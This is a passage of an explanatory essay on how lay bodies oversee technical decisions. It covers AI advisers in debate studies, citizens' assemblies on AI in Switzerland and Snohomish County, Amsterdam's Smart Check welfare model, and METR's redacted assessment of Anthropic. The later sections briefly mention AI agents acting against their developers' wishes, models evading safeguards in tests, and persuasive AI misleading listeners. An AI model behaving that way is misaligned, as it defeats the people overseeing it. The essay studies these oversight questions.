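These experiments measured opinions on public policy, so they don't show how often an AI adviser would lead a council to a wrong technical conclusion. The AI and the debaters also didn't argue against each other. Every listener heard only one side, as in a consultancy, and an opponent might have exposed some of the false claims. A council can partly copy the researchers' restriction by asking for a few short claims at a time, each with the page of the vendor's document that supports it, so that a member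 can check.

The council could also have two AI systems argue for and against the tool. Two copies of the same model may share mistakes, so by Goldman's formula their agreement may add very little evidence. It is better to take the second model from another company, although it may have been trained on much of the same material.

Who supplies the adviser matters here too. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build persuasive AI could decide which positions it argues for. If the rota tool's vendor offers the council a free assistant to explain the tool, the nurses would be taking advice from the company they are supposed to check. A consumer group that asks a developer's chatbot about that developer's safety record has the same problem, even if the group pays for the subscription.

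An AI adviser also has no more access than the people who use it. It can point out that the vendor gives no error rate for night shifts, but the council still has to get that figure from the vendor.

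## Citizens' assemblies and client councils on AI, where the organiser supplies the experts

In the debate experiments, the researchers decided which advisers each judge would hear. Members of citizens' assemblies are in much the same position, because the organiser usually invites the speakers, writes the briefing and sets the timetable. An assembly is a group of residents, picked by lot, who study a public question for several days and then recommend what the authorities should do. The OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, which promotes them.

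Client councils are standing bodies through which the users of a public service advise the office that runs it. They have more time than an assembly, and their members often know the service from experience. But they also tend to depend on whatever the office shows them.

### Where experts enter an assembly

The organiser first writes to thousands of randomly chosen addresses. Few people reply, and those who do are not typical, so the organiser holds a second draw among the volunteers to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and so on. The members then hear from experts, discuss the question in small groups with facilitators, draft proposals and vote on them.

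Experts are most visible in the learning phase, but by then the organiser has worded the question and chosen the speakers, which can largely determine the answer. Experts can also shape the result later. At the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, specialists advised the working groups on their drafts, and a committee of lawyers turned proposals into legal text.

Some organisers share the choice of speakers with an advisory board that includes people from opposing camps. Each camp can then object if the list leaves it out, although a view that nobody on the board holds may still be missed. Danish consensus conferences, which began in the late 1980s, gave members more control. A lay panel spent two weekends preparing and wrote its own questions. It also helped choose the experts who would answer them in public, usually starting from the organiser's list. By then, members had learned enough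 to know what they wanted to ask. This process takes more time, and few assemblies copy it in full.

### How much witnesses sway members

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, followed a citizens' jury on a disputed road through the rainforest in Queensland, Australia. They measured jurors' attitudes at several stages and found that these changed more during the information phase, when jurors visited the site and questioned witnesses, than during the discussion that followed. The jury had only about a dozen members, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern is common, the person who plans the information phase has more influence than the chair of the discussion.

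A large change of opinion doesn't prove manipulation, because people ought to change their minds when they learn something. In *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, Roberts, Lightbody, Low and Elstub (2020) studied the witnesses in three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland. They discuss how organisers may want a witness to explain a subject neutrally or to argue for one side, two roles that are hard to combine. Jurors can allow for an advocate's bias, like any adviser's, only if they know about it.

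The French climate convention is the best-known test of whether experts take over. Ter-Minassian reports that some members felt steered. Giraudet and colleagues (2022), who observed the sessions, concluded in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* that the organisers and their experts contributed a great deal to the proposals but didn't take away the citizens' freedom of choice. These accounts can both be true, because the assembly had 150 members and their experiences could differ. But observers can only see what members did with the options they were given. To find out how much the choice of speakers mattered, someone would have to run the same assembly twice with different experts, which would be expensive.

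### Two assemblies on AI

A university organised the assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, and local politicians backed the one in Snohomish County, north of Seattle. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, describes the Swiss assembly.

| | French-speaking Switzerland | Snohomish County |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Four days in November 2025 | Six days in May and June 2026 |
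| Invitations | 7,000 letters | 15,000 letters |
| Members | 40 | 40 recruited, 32 came, 29 finished |
| Organiser | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva | Civic Genius, a nonprofit programme |
| Funders | EPFL AI Center and Stiftung Mercator Schweiz | Five foundations |
| Result | 20 proposals | 35 recommendations with at least 80% support |

### The Swiss assembly and its host

Of the 7,000 people who received a letter, 734 answered a survey about AI and 177 said they could attend for four days. Graduates made up 49% of these volunteers, compared with 44% of all respondents. The second draw corrected for this, perhaps too strongly, as graduates made up 37.5% of the assembly.

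Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center and one of the organisers, gave the introduction to AI on the first day and spoke again on the second. The other speakers the EPFL AI Center names are Olga Baranova, from the association CH++, and two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. Demoscan, an association that specialises in assemblies chosen by lot, designed and facilitated the process. The members chose their five priorities themselves, but the final report doesn't mention a way for them to call other witnesses.

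An organiser that is also the host, a funder and the source of the main expert could easily influence the result without intending to. Salathé's introduction covered open AI models and Swiss initiatives. Among other things, the assembly proposed lasting public funding for AI research, and gave EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss open model that EPFL helped to build, as examples of possible recipients. By the end, members viewed AI more favourably on average than at the start, a statistically significant change.

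All of this could have innocent explanations. In the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so the members might have wanted to fund universities anyway. People may also fear AI less once they understand it. And an AI enthusiast would have disliked several of the proposals. The members wanted to tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, create an independent body to audit AI, and let authors refuse the use of their work by AI. They also said an "all-AI" world didn't appeal to them.

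In an exit survey that 39 members completed, they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This suggests that nobody bullied them, but it can't show that the selection of speakers was balanced, because people who have heard one set of experts don't know what another set would have told them. The organisers could have given the same questionnaires to some of the more than one hundred other volunteers, either without an assembly or after an assembly with different speakers. That would have helped them separate the effect of these experts from the effect of simply thinking about AI for two weeks.

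No authority had promised to act on the 20 proposals, which the EPFL AI Center calls a working basis for academic, institutional and political reflection. Swiss politicians can cite any they like, or ignore them all without giving a reason.

### Snohomish County and the missing witnesses

The Snohomish assembly grew out of news reports in 2025, based on public records, that officials in nearby cities were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. A Republican and a Democrat on the county council proposed AI as the topic for an assembly. According to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), the council had approved the process by three votes to one and was expected to say which recommendations it would adopt and why. The council therefore had a greater obligation to the assembly's members than anyone had in Switzerland.

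Civic Genius recruited 40 members, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* and National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* both give that as the assembly's size. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final decisions. Each member received $500 for about 40 hours' work, or about $12.50 an hour.

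Civic Genius gathered the information for the members and seems to have chosen most of the speakers. They included specialists from the University of Washington, a law professor, a city council member who also works for Dell, and a former prime minister of Norway who was in town. Another speaker was Al Hleileh, head of Civic Marketplace, a company involved in government purchasing. People in his business know how governments buy AI, but they also have an interest in those purchases continuing. Barrett and Greene quote Hleileh's praise for the members at length in an article that his company supported.

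His description of their questions is still informative. They asked what happens to residents' data when someone buys the vendor, and who is responsible when an algorithm influences a decision about a permit or a benefit. They also asked how a system can be wrong in a particular case as well as on average. He says people in government technology usually ask him about purchasing timetables and technical standards. Members with no background in AI had asked the questions that matter most to the people these systems affect.

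No county employee spoke to the Snohomish County assembly, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), so members had nobody to ask about the county's own systems. They saw a list of AI tools already in use, including cameras that read licence plates, Microsoft's Copilot and Cora, which helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. "Why are we here if they're already using this," one member asked, with an expletive. Nate Nehring, one of the sponsoring council members, had recommended sending IT staff, but the county executive kept them away to protect the independence of the process.

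The executive had a point, since staff who had bought the tools might have defended them. But the members could have questioned those staff with an outside expert in the room, as lawyers question a company's engineers in court. Excluding the staff made the assembly less dependent on the county's views, but it also meant members learned less of what the county knew.

One debate shows the effect of this. A group proposed that the county should stop using any AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15%. Others thought the limit should be closer to 5%. An assembly is a proper place to decide how many mistakes residents should put up with, but no single number can sensibly settle the question. If a tool suggests questions for 1,000 emergency calls, a 5% error rate means it gets 50 calls wrong. That may hardly matter if the operator notices every time, but it is intolerable if three of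 those callers are having heart attacks. For a tool that transcribes training videos, 15% might be fine. Someone from the county could have told the members what kinds of error Cora made and what operators did about them.

The organisers also had to decide what counted as relevant. Jessica Rhodes, a member who opposed AI largely on environmental grounds, said that facilitators dismissed environmental concerns and kept returning the group to the set topic. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, says in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) that the organisers had to keep to the question on which the county council wanted guidance. Rhodes and a few others pushed back by writing environmental recommendations, unpaid and in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix.

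The voting rule also affected the outcome. Of 29 members, 24 had to support a recommendation for it to reach 80%. A recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or job classes, got 79%, which was 23 people if everyone voted, one too few. It could still go into the final report as having "broad support", but not among the 35. Some of the most popular recommendations would require very little of the county. For example, more than 95% agreed that it should consider the budget implications. Others would change what the county does. One would require an employee to check any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident and offer a way to appeal.

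The members also recommended a permanent oversight board of independent technical experts, residents and county employees. It would classify AI systems by risk and decide how to audit them. The Swiss members proposed an audit body for similar work. Such a board is a sensible response to the members' own lack of time and access, but it raises the same questions about who appoints the experts, who pays them and what they may see.

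Members presented their report in July 2026. Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* that the county council recognised their work, but this doesn't commit the council to anything. Jared Mead, the other council member behind the project, had said that the council probably couldn't adopt everything. He also admitted that he and most other elected officials had little idea how government staff used AI, so the people who would decide on the recommendations knew hardly more about the county's systems than the assembly did.

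### What Amsterdam showed its welfare recipients

Unlike the two assemblies, a client council in Amsterdam had to judge a particular AI system. The fullest account is *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, available from the Pulitzer Center.

In 2019 the city began work on Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. Caseworkers were already doing this, but more than half of the investigations they prompted found nothing wrong. Officials hoped the model would reduce investigations of innocent people and find more real errors. It used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and was trained on the results of about 3,400 earlier investigations. Its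 design let officials see how each piece of information raised or lowered an applicant's score.

The city consulted its data protection officer, a city commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups.

According to openresearch.amsterdam, the project team gave the Participation Council an in-depth presentation in late 2021 on the model's purpose, its data and variables, an analysis of bias, and the effect on caseworkers' jobs. The team then answered questions, and there were two more meetings. This was more than many vendors offer, but the council saw what the developers had prepared, and neither account mentions the council having its own adviser. The city paid Deloitte 35,000 euros, which would have paid for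 an adviser to the council for 42 days at the daily rate the German government assumed for a works council's AI expert.

In March 2022, the council told the city to stop. It objected to variables such as year of birth, because it thought treating someone's age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. It also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it was troubled that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

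The city removed age and some other variables and continued with the project. In May 2022, two months after the council's advice, the city's analysts found that the first version of the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. To correct for nationality, the analysts gave less weight in training to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had made a significant error, and more weight to similar cases with Western applicants. In tests, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared.

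During a pilot in 2023, the city ran almost 1,600 real applications through the model. Smart Check was biased again, but in the opposite direction, now wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November because the city couldn't be sure the model didn't discriminate.

The two accounts disagree about whether the model otherwise worked. Pulitzer Center reports that it flagged more applicants than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms. The journalists' account is more persuasive because they had obtained several versions of the model and data on how it scored real applicants. Both accounts agree that the city couldn't rule out discrimination, which was its stated reason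 for stopping.

### How much of this needed a technical adviser

The Participation Council reached the same conclusion as the city 20 months before the city did, apparently without an expert of its own. Three bodies with far more relevant training had approved the project. This might suggest that lay overseers can do without advisers, at least when they know the people a system will affect.

The case supports part of that. People don't need to understand machine learning to decide whether a city should score everyone who asks for help, or whether year of birth is an acceptable reason for suspicion. The expert bodies may well have been right on the narrower question of whether the city had followed good procedure. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, said the city had used every responsible-AI tool for something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". In November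 2023 he too recommended that the city stop.

But the council's advice may also have been right partly by luck. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check. If he was right, its objection was weak evidence against this particular model, because the council would also have objected to a version that turned out to be fairer than the caseworkers.

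The council's argument about the 3% also had a gap that an adviser could have found in an afternoon. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 24 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the honest applicants, it flags 121 people, of whom 97, or 80%, have done nothing wrong. This would have been a strong point for the council, but the city could have answered that the 3% measured something else, because Smart Check looked for any application that needed further investigation, including those with honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud. Knowing the share of applications that needed investigation would have helped the council either strengthen its argument or see that it was weaker than it thought.

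An adviser would have helped the council most by comparing the model with the existing system. The city's tests showed that caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, and when the project ended, every application went back to the caseworkers. When reporters asked Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, about discrimination in the existing system, she said the council had always pointed it out. A data scientist could have helped the council demand figures on that discrimination, and perhaps a remedy, instead of only a halt to Smart Check.

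De Zwart's other warning would also have been hard for the members to develop alone. He pointed out that changing the weight of past cases might make the model fairer to migrants overall but still unfair to migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The journalists later found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, and the city confirmed that it hadn't checked for this. Lay members who knew many single parents on welfare might have suggested the check, but someone with access to the data had to run it.

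Above all, the Participation Council lacked power. Unlike a German works council, which can refuse to agree to software that monitors employees, it could only advise. It got some variables removed and then stopped engaging with the project. Even the elected city council learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. An adviser might have sharpened the Participation Council's objections without obliging anyone to act on them.

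The Participation Council no longer exists. The city repealed the ordinance behind it (Gemeente Amsterdam, *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*, 2024) after its executive proposed this on 12 December 2023. The proposal came only a few weeks after Smart Check ended, but the timing alone is no reason to connect the two.

### Should an assembly set the pace of frontier AI?

Some people want assemblies to decide much larger questions. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI developers and national governments. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, wrote the essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister.

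Landemore and Tang start from the fact that leaders of several AI companies said in September 2026 that development should slow down, yet none can safely slow down alone. The United States and China face the same difficulty with each other. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave and catch a hare. Every hunter would prefer the stag, but one who expects others to leave will go after a hare.

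With made-up numbers, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to a developer, racing is worth 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival also slows down, the developer does better to slow down when

$$4p>3$$

or when *p* is above 75%. Nobody has to force it to cooperate if it can be confident enough about its rival. Landemore and Tang argue that such confidence takes verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Developers have promised outside evaluators deep access to their systems. But if a developer engages the evaluators and also defines the risk thresholds, the findings won't reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government.

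This is a good argument for taking the thresholds out of developers' hands. Engineers are no better qualified than other people to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for faster medical research. It is a weaker argument for using an assembly as the witness. Its members couldn't see for themselves whether a developer was keeping to the agreed pace, so they would have to rely on evaluators, and probably on other specialists to explain the evaluators' findings. Many people who know these systems well have worked for the developers. Unless Washington and Beijing both trusted how the assembly got its experts, its verdict might not raise *p* for either.

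Seven weeks earlier, Xiyue (2026), a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, had argued in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are well suited to working out what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue would keep them away from diagnosing technical incidents, which takes speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had helped to set in advance.

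Experience supports Xiyue on timing. Snohomish County took about a year after the council's vote to finish recommendations on the county government's use of ordinary software. An assembly could set a rule for the pace of AI development in that time, but it couldn't decide whether a model due for release next week had broken the rule.

The line between values and technical matters is less clear than Xiyue suggests. The argument in Snohomish over 5% or 15% was about values, but the members still needed facts about the tools to have it properly. An assembly deciding how often an advanced model may evade its safeguards in tests would need such facts too. Reviewing an institution's conduct also involves technical evidence, such as what the company should have concluded from a test result at the time. Assemblies could do both jobs, but they would need experts, and ideally the right to call some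 of their own once they had learned what to ask.

*AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy, including Landemore's earlier work, for concentrating on temporary groups chosen by lot, and argues for more attention to lasting publics. An assembly that sets a limit on risk one year will have disbanded by the next, so it can't object if a developer then reinterprets the limit. A standing council of affected people could object, as long as the authority it criticises can't abolish it.

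## Frontier AI developers and the outside evaluators they let in

An assembly that tried to set the pace of frontier AI development would depend on people with inside access to the companies that build the most capable models. Apart from some government institutes, these are mostly evaluators the companies have invited. The public, investors and most legislators can read what these evaluators publish but did not choose them.

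### How an evaluation comes about

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the best-known evaluators, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

Outside evaluation starts when a developer agrees to take part. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators such as METR ongoing "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

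Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work. METR is funded mainly by donations, and it refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models. METR is therefore more financially independent of the company it examines than a German works council's expert, whose fees the employer pays.

METR and the developer also agree on what METR must keep secret and who may edit its report. Under the strictest of METR's six confidentiality levels, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are studying, and they use codenames for it, according to METR (2026). The public may not know that an evaluation is taking place.

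A developer's right to edit an outside evaluator's report varies between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For METR's larger assessment, published two weeks later, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so. Although these terms were better for METR, Anthropic removed far more, presumably because METR had seen much more that a rival would want.

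### What METR found at Anthropic

The larger assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next, a company's systems may improve faster than outsiders, or even its own staff, can check them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Brinsa adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR saw scores for unreleased models and got more access than it had expected, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try those models.

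The main calculation uses an index that combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, a ratio of 1.9 would mean that scores rose by 19 points a year after that date if they had been rising by 10 points a year before it.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
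| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the test scores alone don't establish that the pace of progress has doubled. Most of the team still concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this conclusion to tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, and they relied partly on evidence that the public can't see.

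METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. As Brinsa points out, researchers who can prepare an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run. A journalist or legislator who had seen only the polls might have concluded that AI made research as a whole 12 times faster.

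### What Anthropic removed

METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was able to publish its broadest conclusions and a table describing the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

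Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a serious reason, because a rival could use details of which methods had worked, or what was holding the company back, to decide where to spend its money. Publishing those details might also speed up the whole industry, which gives people who fear rapid AI progress a reason to hesitate before demanding it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, also made this argument and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

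But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular deletion. Anthropic also made the final decision itself. In a lawsuit, a judge can rule on what stays confidential, and the other side's experts can often read the confidential material under a court order not to disclose it. Anthropic could do something similar by showing the evidence to a second evaluator, or by agreeing to publish it after a year or two, when it would be less useful to rivals.

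A second evaluator would be particularly valuable here. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have reached a different figure.

Outside evaluations can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, a subject that may reveal less about how to build a better model.

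Anthropic also narrowed the assessment while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR reached a conclusion. The check would have provided some of the most useful evidence on whether the company was putting enough effort into safety.

### What the public was told in August

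METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a factor of two. Anthropic considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

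Anthropic's public sentence may still have been literally true. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) shows that the company was comparing its research speed with what it would have been without AI. METR's doubling includes every cause. Suppose progress used to run at a speed of 1 and now runs at 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without the extra help from AI, the speed would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by

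$$\frac{2}{1.2}\approx 1.7$$

which is less than two. But few readers would have guessed from the public sentence that the company thought a factor above two was plausible.

The difference matters because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. No layperson could have discovered this from the public report, so it is the best evidence that inviting METR in gave the public information it would otherwise have lacked.

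### What a lay reader can check

A lay reader can't check METR's main estimate but can check a good deal about METR itself, because its reports disclose who had editing rights, where redactions affected the findings, and what conflicts of interest existed. For example, one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

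Readers can also consider how METR has reviewed Anthropic's work before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. For instance, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence from outside the report supported that conclusion. METR probably would not have published the criticism if it only wanted to please Anthropic.

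Any slant in the November estimate is harder to adjust for. News of rapid progress may alarm the public but please investors. People who join METR because they worry about losing control of AI may also be quicker to believe that progress is accelerating. METR's criticism of the August report is easier to trust, since it could annoy the company that controls METR's access.

Most people will see only a simplified version of the finding. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as fast as a year ago, but omits the restriction to well-specified tasks. The newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, which makes METR's judgement sound like the output of a calculation.

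In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She says that companies' claims about safety are often too vague for anyone to verify, so outsiders need concrete evidence more than a verdict. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can also judge the evaluators, and companies will find it harder to get away with using friendly ones. METR's November assessment falls well short of that standard. Anthropic chose to make the redactions, but METR had accepted terms that allowed them.

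### Independence without authority

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules that accountants follow would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

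An evaluator that refuses a company's money still depends on the company for access. METR needs permission from the company it is examining and can lose its access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself said its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. In California, by contrast, utilities can't shut the consumer group TURN out of cases in which it opposes them.

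Gyges is also right that Amodei's comparison with banking goes too far. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and a supervisor who finds a serious problem can report it to a public authority with legal powers. If METR finds a serious problem, it can publish only what its agreement allows.

Gyges goes further and says that presenting METR as a check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The record doesn't support that well, because METR has twice published findings that embarrassed Anthropic. An inspector who can't give orders can still tell legislators that they need to act, but there is a danger that legislators will see the inspector at work and assume the problem is being handled.

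### Licensing the verifiers

One proposal would give evaluators an official role by having a state license expert bodies, usually called independent verification organisations, to set technical criteria and check whether developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a version of this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their design, the government chooses the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and requires companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed private body. These bodies compete to find the best methods.

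California's Senate Bill 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, applied a similar idea to AI in 2025. Under an early version, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify developers that volunteered. A certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence if sued over an injury or property damage that its AI had caused.

That reward would have given developers a strong reason to take part, but it would also have moved power from jurors to verifiers. If a similar defence had covered Tesla's Autopilot, the company could have answered the victims' engineers in Miami with a certificate, and the jurors might never have decided whether the design was acceptable.

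The main objection to such schemes is that the developer chooses and pays the verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities likewise paid the agencies that rated those securities. A bank could approach several agencies and hire the one with the most favourable view, so a strict agency risked losing business.

Shopping around can do harm even if every verifier is honest. The independent adviser in the earlier example approved 30% of unsafe systems, and that adviser's approval left a 7% chance that a system was unsafe. Now let the developer try three equally good verifiers, whose mistakes are independent, and show the public only an approval. The chance that at least one approves an unsafe system is

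$$1-0.7^3\approx 66\%$$

Nearly every safe system gets a certificate too, so the chance that a certified system is unsafe rises to about 14%. That is almost as bad as relying on the slanted adviser, even though none of the three verifiers is slanted.

Supporters of licensing reply that the state can prevent a race to the bottom by judging verifiers on their results and revoking the licence of any that approves dangerous systems. This is a good reply where harm is common and appears quickly, as with software that sends many customers wrong bills. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes, because a lax verifier could keep a clean record for years. Official recognition alone is not enough either, since US regulators had formally recognised the main credit-rating agencies for decades before the 2008 financial crisis.

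Changing who chooses and pays the evaluators would deal with the problem more directly. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own auditor. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring smoke is easier than measuring the risk from an AI model, and the experiment changed several things at once. Still, a licensing law could easily adopt random assignment and a central fund, and could require developers to disclose every failed application.

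Even then, the experts would decide what counts as safe enough unless someone else set the limit. An assembly or a legislature could set it, but a licensing law would have to reserve that decision for that body.

### Whether laypeople can send in their own expert

No body of laypeople appears to have both the right and the money to send an expert of its own choice into a frontier developer to examine its models. A works council at an AI company in France or Germany could get an expert to study tools the company introduces for its own staff, but not the dangers its models pose to everyone else. Someone who sues a developer can have experts read its documents, but usually only after the harm is done. California's payments to consumer groups don't cover decisions to release a model, and a citizens' assembly can't make a developer show a specialist anything.

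A committee of the US Congress probably comes closest. Most of its members have no technical training, but it can hire specialists and compel a company to hand over documents. It has no standing right to place an expert inside a developer for eleven weeks, though, and a demand for documents works best when the committee already knows which ones to ask for. METR learned some of what to ask for by talking to Anthropic's researchers, and it could do so only because Anthropic had agreed.
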